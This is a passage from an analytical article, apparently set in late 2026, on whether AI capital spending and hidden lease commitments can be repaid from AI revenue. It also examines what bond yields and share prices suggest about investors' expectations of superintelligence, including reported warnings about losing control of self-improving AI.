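Company accounts, unlike daily share prices, should eventually show whether the fall was a bubble deflating or a temporary panic. People who see a bubble and people who see a sound boom disagree about whether customers will ever pay enough for AI to cover the cost of building it. Customers currently pay far less than the industry spends, but that is normal early in a construction boom, when companies have to build before they can sell.

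### What the companies are spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). At the top of their ranges, their 2026 plans total about $740 billion, an increase of about 80%.

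They have promised to spend much more later. By late October, these four companies and Oracle had over $3 trillion of future commitments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Some of these commitments are unrelated to AI, and some are leases lasting up to 30 years. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s November *Financial Stability Review* cites a forecast of $5.5 trillion for the AI buildout by 2030.

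The strain of AI spending shows up first in free cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending. A company whose business brings in $150 billion in cash and that spends $170 billion on data centers has a free cash flow of −$20 billion, and must use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the shortfall. It can still report a large profit, because depreciating the data centers over five years subtracts only $34 billion a year from profit.

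Free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the ECB's review. The Next Web names Alphabet and Meta among them. Strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow at least until 2026, according to *美联储重磅报告* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's stability report.

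Companies of all kinds had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from under 6% in 2023. The Fed thinks investment could soon outpace the telecommunications boom of the 1990s.

The ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), told members of the European Parliament that the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing had raised their borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. They also pay more than other companies with the same credit ratings, particularly on long-term bonds. The ECB thinks this may be a sign that investors consider the ratings too generous. But Lagarde found no significant effect on European government bond yields and wrote that investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly.

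### Commitments that don't count as debt

Much of what these companies owe doesn't appear on their balance sheets. A hyperscaler can sign a long lease on a data center that someone else will build and own. The owner borrows the money to build it, and lenders agree because the hyperscaler has promised to pay rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease until the building goes into use. The ECB calls such promises "debt-like in economic terms", according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

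Meta, for example, built its $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80%. This arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds yielded 6.58%, a high return for their A+ rating.

Three organizations have tried to add up the commitments:

| Who counted | Companies | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
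| Bloomberg, late October | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | over $3 trillion | Data centers, equipment, energy, leases |
| Federal Reserve, November | Seven large technology companies | over $3 trillion | Leases not yet started, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees |
| ECB, for the second quarter | Bloomberg's five plus Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic | over $4 trillion | All commitments off the balance sheet |

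Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The totals overlap heavily, so their sum would be too high. Even a single total can count the same computing twice. If Anthropic promises to rent a data center from Amazon, which has promised to lease it from a developer, the ECB's figure includes both promises.

The amounts are still very large compared with ordinary debt. Seven technology companies had just over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that their other commitments had been growing faster than that debt.

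A commitment of this kind is harmless if the company can rent out the computing for more than it pays. If it can't, it still has to pay, and the ECB expects the hidden debt to move onto balance sheets and damage credit ratings. The losses would then reach lenders and funds as well as shareholders. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and others involved in the financing. The ECB is more worried about investment funds than about banks. In July, according to Colliander, the hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after betting on AI with borrowed money, and its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion.

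### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. Very few companies with more than $1 billion in quarterly revenue have grown twelvefold in a year.

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144% the quarter before. Those percentages imply that it took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Quarterly revenue therefore rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The smaller dollar increase is a worse sign than the lower growth rate, which is almost inevitable for a company this size, but one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend.

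Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that holders could convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether revenue from customers covers Anthropic's costs.

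The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic had to pay this evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about a third to match those payments, with nothing left for salaries. Anthropic will pass that level within a few quarters if it keeps growing at anything like its recent pace, but it won't be able to afford the commitments if growth stops.

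OpenAI is in a weaker position. It ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. That implies a target of around $62 billion. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters.

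Annualized revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year if current conditions continued. OpenAI calculates its figure by combining income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, based on recent usage. Media reports had put OpenAI's annualized revenue about $20 billion above the figure it gave investors in October. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the difference to the use of different calculation methods rather than to a collapse in sales.

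The Journal's sources mostly blamed the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and Forlini (2026) makes the same connection in the headline *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so its debut can't explain why revenue was flat in October. Insiders also said that existing customers weren't increasing their spending, an explanation that covers the whole period and is more worrying. Some of those customers may have moved to Anthropic. If so, the stall would be bad for OpenAI and its suppliers but wouldn't show that demand for AI had weakened.

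OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion last quarter. If its revenue was close to $12.5 billion, a quarter of the annualized figure, it spent about $26 billion, or more than two dollars for every dollar it received. Blake cites internal projections, first reported by the Financial Times, that OpenAI will use about $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, an average of $56 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, which would last a little over four months at the projected average rate.

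An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that the company's advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. Neither advertising nor these new areas have yet increased OpenAI's total revenue.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the four big spenders buy $740 billion of assets in 2026, the assets last five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. A rough formula gives the yearly income they need:

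yearly income needed = (cost ÷ years of use) + (cost × required return)

The first part is $740 billion ÷ 5, or $148 billion a year, to replace the assets as they wear out. The second is 10% of $740 billion, or $74 billion a year, to pay the investors. Together, the companies would need $222 billion a year for five years, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If running costs took 40 cents of every dollar of sales, they would need annual sales of $370 billion.

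The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Years of use | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $284 billion | $321 billion | $358 billion |
| 5 | $185 billion | $222 billion | $259 billion |
| 6 | $160 billion | $197 billion | $234 billion |
| 10 | $111 billion | $148 billion | $185 billion |

The formula is somewhat too strict because it charges a return on the full $740 billion every year, even as the owners recover their money. Treating the investment as a five-year loan at 10% interest, repaid in equal payments, lowers the requirement from $222 billion to $195 billion. The formula also oversimplifies by giving every asset the same life. If 40% of the money went on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and the rest on chips that last five, the same rough formula would give $178 billion.

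Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of about $118 billion, with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. If all of that revenue went to the owners of these assets, it would cover 53% of the $222 billion.

Yearly income of roughly $222 billion would cover only the 2026 spending of $740 billion. Spending the same amount in 2027 would require another $222 billion a year, and so on until the first assets wore out, by which time the required yearly income would have passed $1 trillion. On the same assumptions, assets worth $5.5 trillion would need about $1.65 trillion a year.

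If Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion every quarter for a year, as it did in the latest quarter, its annualized revenue would rise by about $87 billion. That would be a huge increase for one company, but well short of $222 billion.

### How long chips stay useful

How many years the chips last matters more in this calculation than the return, and nobody knows that number yet. Michael Burry has criticized how companies report profits, saying they assume their chips will last too long. The chips' lifespan also determines whether the spending pays off.

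Chips usually lose value because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, rather than because they break. Owners then have to rent out the old chips for less. Running an old chip is still worthwhile as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. But a chip can cover those costs for years and still earn much too little to repay its purchase price.

A chip that earns $10,000 after running costs in its first year would earn $50,000 over five years if its income never fell. If newer chips pushed its income down by 30% a year, it would earn only about $27,700, although it would run for just as long. At that rate of decline, the $740 billion would have to earn about $330 billion in the first year to return 10%, compared with $195 billion under the loan-style calculation.

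When computing is in short supply, customers will rent old chips at high prices because they can't get new ones. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that computing was scarce in the third quarter of 2026. But scarcity also encourages companies to build, and the four largest builders are all expanding at once. Rents could fall quickly when the new data centers open.

A short chip life is more dangerous when companies borrow to buy the chips. The ECB warned that the companies' debts run longer than the useful lives of many of the assets bought with them, especially advanced chips. A company that borrows $10 billion for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five will have to replace them halfway through the loan, while still owing the original $10 billion.

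### What laboratory revenue leaves out

Comparing $118 billion with $222 billion is unfair to the hyperscalers in some ways, because part of their capital spending has little to do with AI. Amazon builds warehouses, and all of the cloud companies need servers for the ordinary storage, websites and business software that customers were paying for long before ChatGPT.

Advertising matters even more. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and if the choices improve, advertisers pay more. None of that income appears in an AI laboratory's revenue. Under the rough formula, Meta's $145 billion of spending would need to bring in about $44 billion a year. Leaving Meta out lowers the requirement for the other three to about $179 billion, and the two laboratories' revenue would cover 66% of that. Google also earns money from its own AI models through search advertising and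 subscriptions. It is hard to tell how much of this income AI produced, since Meta's and Google's advertising was growing before the boom.

Cloud companies also rent AI computing and sell AI software directly to banks, retailers and other businesses. This revenue helps pay for AI spending, but some of it is easily counted twice. If customers pay an AI laboratory $100, and the laboratory pays a cloud company $120 for computing, using investors' money to cover the difference, the two companies together report $220 of revenue, though customers have paid only $100. The cloud company's AI sales look healthy as long as investors keep paying. This resembles circular financing but doesn't require any deal between supplier and customer.

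A sound total of AI revenue would therefore include what outside customers pay the laboratories and what they pay cloud companies directly, plus the extra advertising revenue that AI brings in. Outsiders have to estimate most of this because the hyperscalers report their results by division, and AI contributes to several divisions. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

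Other omissions make the comparison too generous. The laboratories don't pass all their revenue on to data center owners, since they also have to pay their staff. Besides the four companies, Oracle, CoreWeave and others are building data centers and need income from many of the same customers.

### Is revenue catching up or falling behind?

People who think the boom is sound argue that no earlier technology brought in revenue this quickly, and Anthropic's twelvefold increase is their best evidence. If the two laboratories' combined revenue doubled again, it would exceed the $222 billion in the example. Anthropic also signed expensive short-term contracts for more computing, which suggests that it had more demand than it could serve. On this view, it makes sense to build ahead of revenue, because data centers take years to plan and build and customers won't wait.

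The most direct objection is that revenue may double, but if companies also buy another $740 billion of assets, the required income doubles too. Capital spending by the four companies is already rising by about $330 billion a year. Slower growth at both laboratories in the same autumn also counts against the optimists' view, even if OpenAI's problems are partly specific to the company.

Competition could also keep revenue down even as use of AI rises sharply. The ECB said current share prices depend on "ambitious earnings expectations" that cheaper AI models could upset, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). If prices halved, customers would have to use twice as much AI for revenue to stay level. They might well do so, because cheaper AI would be worth using for many more tasks. But the benefit would then go mainly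 to customers, and data centers would still have to repay their lenders.

The optimists have the better evidence on demand, since revenue growth like Anthropic's is hard to explain unless many customers find AI valuable. But the evidence on cost favors the pessimists, because companies have committed themselves to spending that only pays off if growth stays very fast for several more years. A slowdown that would be unremarkable in most industries would leave some of them unable to pay. OpenAI and the data center companies that depend on it are in the most danger. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could use their other businesses to absorb large losses, although their shareholders would suffer.

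### AI's effect on the US economy

In the long run, businesses will keep paying for AI only if it saves them money or helps them produce more. Those gains should eventually appear in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour.

So far the effect of building AI is easier to see than the effect of using it. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data center construction has raised US output by about 0.3%. The figure is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips made in Taiwan, which add to output abroad. Extra spending by households whose shares rose in value brings the total to about 0.6%. A lasting fall in share prices would reduce that spending.

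Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, provides some evidence of them. US industries more exposed to AI have had larger productivity gains, partly at the expense of job growth. That is consistent with companies using AI for work they would otherwise have hired people to do. But productivity may have been growing faster anyway in industries that adopt AI early, such as software.

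Weak evidence on productivity is less damaging to the optimists' case than it seems. The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, so $222 billion is about 0.7% of it. If AI companies collected a quarter of the value they created, they would have to raise US output by about 2.8% to earn that much from US customers alone, and by less if they also sold abroad. A gain of that size spread over several years would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the data. To earn $1.65 trillion a year on the same assumptions, they would have to raise output by about 21%, which would show clearly in the data.

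### The figures to watch

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon usually report their October-to-December results in late January and early February, and will probably say then how much they plan to spend in 2027. Plans well above $740 billion, with free cash flow still negative, would mean more borrowing and a higher revenue target. If cloud and advertising sales grew fast enough to turn free cash flow positive without cuts to construction, the pessimists' case would be much weaker. The annual reports will also show whether any company has shortened how long it expects to use its chips.

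Anthropic's fourth-quarter results, its first since going public, should arrive by the end of March 2027. Revenue of about $25 billion would mean it had kept growing by 47% a quarter. About $22 billion would mean revenue had grown by the same dollar amount as in the third quarter, and anything much lower would suggest that demand was leveling off. The company's operating profit or loss will show whether computing has become cheaper for it.

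The Federal Reserve and the ECB normally publish stability reports in the spring, and the next ones will include new figures for debt and commitments. OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish its accounts, so reliable figures may not be available until it issues the prospectus required before it can sell shares to the public.

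## What share prices say about the approach of superintelligence

In the break-even calculation, AI is a product that businesses buy to save money or produce more. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects AI to become far more than that. On Sunday 22 November, two days after the Nasdaq's lowest close of the autumn, he published a post titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". If he is right, it may seem strange that investors had been selling shares in the companies building superintelligence.

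### Wang's warning

Wang was responding to a mathematical proof. On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the hardest open problem in their field. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that the proof had passed several important computer checks.

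Wang considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he concluded from the proof that models would clearly be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". They could then design their own successors, which would design better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of this process if nothing constrained it, or of an AI 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. He also expected AI to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

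The argument is stronger on direction than on timing. A computer can check a proof, but AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and expensive chips. Wang partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the remaining obstacles were no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Some of those could take years to overcome, so investors can't tell from the proof when superintelligence will arrive.

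Wang also accused his own industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and worrying only about how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He urged companies to leave their "default path", but Kanchwala noted that Wang did not say whether Meta was on it.

### The reactions and Meta's interest

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a Next Web count cited by Lichtenberg. It alarmed people on both sides of US politics. Jon Favreau, once President Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to stop the laboratories from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed similar warnings from other AI companies and asked how many more it would take for an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

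Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). She had already supported a bill to limit its development.

Wang gave Favreau the same answer he had given the industry: "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and cited a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that all laboratories use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

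Meta has a financial interest in how people read the warning, because a belief that superintelligence is close helps to justify its huge capital spending. Zuckerberg's proposal would also probably suit Meta, which earns its money from advertising to the people who use its apps. It would be a greater burden on a laboratory whose plans depended on automating research. But Wang's post doesn't read like an advertisement for Meta's shares. It strengthened calls for regulation that could hurt the company, and its tone was very different from that of Zuckerberg's August essay, which found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom".

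### Investors may not expect superintelligence soon

The simplest explanation for the fall is that investors disagree with Wang. They lose money if they misjudge the future, so they have good reason to study AI closely. If they expected superintelligence within a few years and thought AI companies would profit from it, they should have been buying those companies' shares.

Share prices alone can't show whether investors think superintelligence is approaching, because they also depend on how much return investors require. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking instead at real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation). They considered two extreme outcomes, one in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and another in which it causes human extinction.

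Expecting superintelligence to bring either great wealth or death should raise real interest rates. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be ten times richer or dead in ten years, and those who expect to be richer may prefer to borrow. If many people think like this, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract the remaining savers.

Chow and his coauthors start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

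*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience (including the fear of dying), *g* is consumption growth, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

They then tested the link between growth and real rates on past data, using inflation-protected government bonds from the US, Britain and other countries, and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and they rose when those expectations rose. But to avoid outliers, the researchers left out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The data therefore provide little evidence of how markets would react to the prospect of 30% growth.

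In an earlier version, published as a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

### What the 5% Treasury yield implies

Real rates have since risen. *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) splits the ten-year Treasury yield of about 5% on 4 December into a real yield of 2.90%, which is what buyers of the government's inflation-protected bonds earn on top of inflation, and the 2.11% inflation rate that bond prices implied. The ten-year yield had risen by 0.90 percentage points in a year, all of it in the real yield, so the real yield had been about 2% a year earlier.

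The Ramsey rule gives a rough idea of what a 2.90% real yield could mean. Suppose the yield would be 2% without transformative AI, and that there is some chance that in five years growth will jump to 30% a year. At 2% a year, a bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in ten years costs about $82. If investors were certain of the jump, they would require 31% a year for the last five years, and the bond would cost about $23. An investor who gave the jump a 10% chance would pay the weighted average of these prices, about $76, for a yield of 2.8%.

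| Chance of 30% growth starting in five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 15.6% |

On these assumptions, a yield of 2.90% corresponds to a chance of about 12%. If investors believed that, it would be remarkable, though they would still be far less confident than Wang.

But other things explain at least part of the rise, including the interest rate increases that investors expected from the Federal Reserve, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Rises Above 5% as Oil Prices Advance* (2026). Borrowing to build data centers also pushes up real rates, whether or not the data centers lead to superintelligence. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), the real yield climbed from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. Alpöge announced the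 proof after that, so it can't have caused the climb.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A more serious problem is that yields seem to fall, rather than rise, when AI improves. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

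Bond yields move for many reasons, so the researchers checked whether chance could explain the pattern. They picked random dates in the same years and measured the change in yields around them, repeating this 5,000 times. Over three weeks on either side of a release, the probability of falls as large as the real ones arising by chance was about 4%, after a correction for the number of bonds tested. Over six weeks on either side, it was about 13%, which is much less convincing.

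The pattern was stronger after they sorted the releases by what each suggested about the speed of progress. They checked whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, moved closer or further away around each release. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that made general AI seem nearer.

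Chow and his coauthors would predict the opposite if investors took the releases as a sign of explosive growth or extinction. If the Ramsey rule is right, investors responded to better AI by expecting less growth or a lower risk of catastrophe. In a simple version of the model, each release would have reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

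Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, offers one of them, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Workers who expect to lose out want to save more, and they put their savings into safe bonds. Maresca's own earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had predicted higher rates, so the predicted rate depends heavily on the assumptions about who gets rich.

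Another possibility is that AI makes rich households richer and they save much of the gain, which would also raise demand for bonds. A third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO also thinks AI may lower real rates for some years, even if it eventually raises growth.

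Bond yields don't show clearly whether investors expect superintelligence. The real yield rose in 2026, which fits the Ramsey rule, but the study of releases suggests that news of better AI had been lowering yields until then. Anyone who reads the 2.90% as a forecast of AI progress has to explain why such news would have started to raise yields. The 12% in the example above therefore isn't a usable estimate of what investors believe.

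The companies' own spending points to higher expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much growth would justify the capital spending of the five largest US technology companies. In its scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to US output by 2030. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* cautions that the highest scenarios are unlikely because they need two further productivity booms, each with a 50% chance. The method also assumes that managers are spending sensibly, which people who see a bubble deny.

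### Markets may be slow

A second explanation is that investors haven't yet understood how quickly AI is improving. Two publications from November support the claim that progress has sped up.

On 20 November, the day of the Nasdaq's low, the research organization METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The tasks mostly involve software, so the result doesn't show that AI can do other jobs equally well.

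Ten days earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. Before the update, the forecaster who expected this soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50%. They now put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

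If investors believed those odds and expected such AI to bring 30% growth within five years, the ten-year real yield in the earlier example would be between 5.0% and 8.6%. The actual yield was 2.90%. The forecasters may be right about AI but wrong about growth, since factories, power plants and laws take time to change. But if the Ramsey rule holds, a gap that large suggests that either the forecasters or bond investors will have to change their minds.

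Investors might be slow for ordinary reasons. Fund managers who bet on a distant event can lose their clients while they wait, as GQG did when it bet against AI shares. People who bet on fast progress face the same danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned a widely read essay on the future of AI into a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. It managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *As AI bubble warnings mount* (Goldman, 2025). Its borrowing nearly ruined it in July 2026. Aschenbrenner may still be right about superintelligence, but that would not have helped investors who had to sell in July.

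Betting on extinction is even harder, because no one would survive to collect. An investor could profit only if other people became frightened and prices moved beforehand. The people most worried about AI therefore have little reason to trade on their beliefs, so prices may reflect those beliefs poorly.

Investors' slowness explains only part of what happened, though. If they had ignored METR and the AI Futures Project, AI shares should have stayed where they were, but they fell steeply, so something else must have moved them, such as the trouble at Nvidia. Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, possibly because some outsiders had tried it early. Bond investors, at least, seem to react quickly to AI progress rather than overlook it.

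### Shareholders may not get the gains

Under the third explanation, investors may believe that AI is becoming much more capable but doubt that shareholders will profit from it, so they need not be slow or skeptical.

Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth 500 if superintelligence arrives and 100 if it doesn't. If investors put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, and care only about the average result, they should pay:

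0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140

Now suppose a breakthrough convinces them that the chance is 30%. It also convinces them that shareholders would keep much less of the gain, so the share would be worth only 150 if superintelligence arrived. The price becomes:

0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 100 = 115

The price falls by 18%, even though investors now think superintelligence is three times as likely. For the price to stay at 140, they would have to expect the share to be worth about 233 if superintelligence arrives. These numbers are invented for illustration, and their resemblance to the Nasdaq's fall of 18.1% is not evidence of anything.

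Shareholders could lose the gains in several ways. If many companies can build equally capable AI, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit. Governments could tax the profits, restrict the most advanced systems or take them over for military reasons. A catastrophe could destroy the companies. Wang's post shows how a breakthrough can raise some of these risks. A proof that made AI look more capable led to a warning about losing control, and within a day a member of Congress again called for a ban.

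Some of the gains may also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy, such as OpenAI, or to companies that don't exist yet.

Some evidence suggests that investors care about who controls AI. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that government bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, and rose around releases of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Open models mean more competition, so investors may expect the gains from AI to be divided differently. But the finding concerns bonds, not shares, and several other explanations could fit it.

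Andrews and Farboodi provide the clearest evidence on shares themselves. They also tracked Nvidia and the S&P 500 around the 30 releases they studied, and neither showed a clear reaction, even when a release made general AI seem nearer. If investors thought faster progress would make Nvidia much richer, its shares should have risen after those releases. But Nvidia's price swings so much that a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in so few releases. Investors may also have already expected the progress.

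### When faster growth lowers share prices

Even if shareholders kept all the gains, the prospect of rapid growth might not raise stock prices overall. Faster growth increases future profits, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises the return investors require. Chow and his coauthors point out that either effect could be larger, depending on *σ*, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2.

The formula used earlier for a fair price, 1 ÷ (required return − growth), shows how this works. Suppose investors require 1% for impatience, *g* ÷ *σ* for growth and 3% for risk. They would then pay these multiples of next year's payout:

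| *σ* | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

Doubling the growth rate lowers the price by a quarter when *σ* is 0.5 and raises it by half when *σ* is 2. People with a low *σ* strongly prefer steady spending. If they expect to be much richer later, they want to spend some of that wealth now and will buy shares only at a discount. An AI company could do better than the market by taking business from other companies, but the higher required return would still reduce what investors pay for its profits.

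### AI shares as insurance

AI shares could also rise because investors fear superintelligence. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who worry that AI will take their jobs and therefore buy AI shares as insurance. If their wages fall, the shares should pay off. People will accept a low average return on insurance, so this demand pushes prices up.

Chen's "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, it raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but ordinary households' share of it halves, leaving them 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends more than triple. The table gives some of the resulting ratios of share price to yearly dividend:

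| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Even a 1% annual chance of a singularity makes AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction reduces this effect, because AI shares insure investors against a singularity only if they survive it. If investors raised their estimate of the annual chance from 0.8% to 1%, but also came to think that one in five singularities would cause extinction, they would pay slightly less for AI shares than before.

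The model fits November's share prices badly unless fear of extinction rose sharply. METR's results and Alpöge's proof should have made a leap in AI seem more likely and insurance against it more valuable, yet AI shares fell much further than others. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, chose the model's numbers rather than estimating them from data, and changing them could change the price ratios a lot. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen says in a preface that one of its propositions, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The error doesn't affect the price ratios.

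Of the three explanations, the one about shareholders' gains most easily fits a rise in capability alongside a fall in share prices. Its weakness is that it can explain a rise in AI shares just as well, depending on how much of the gain investors expect to keep. Testing it would require measuring that expectation separately, for example by asking fund managers what AI companies would be worth if superintelligence arrived.

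### Why the rally says nothing about the warning

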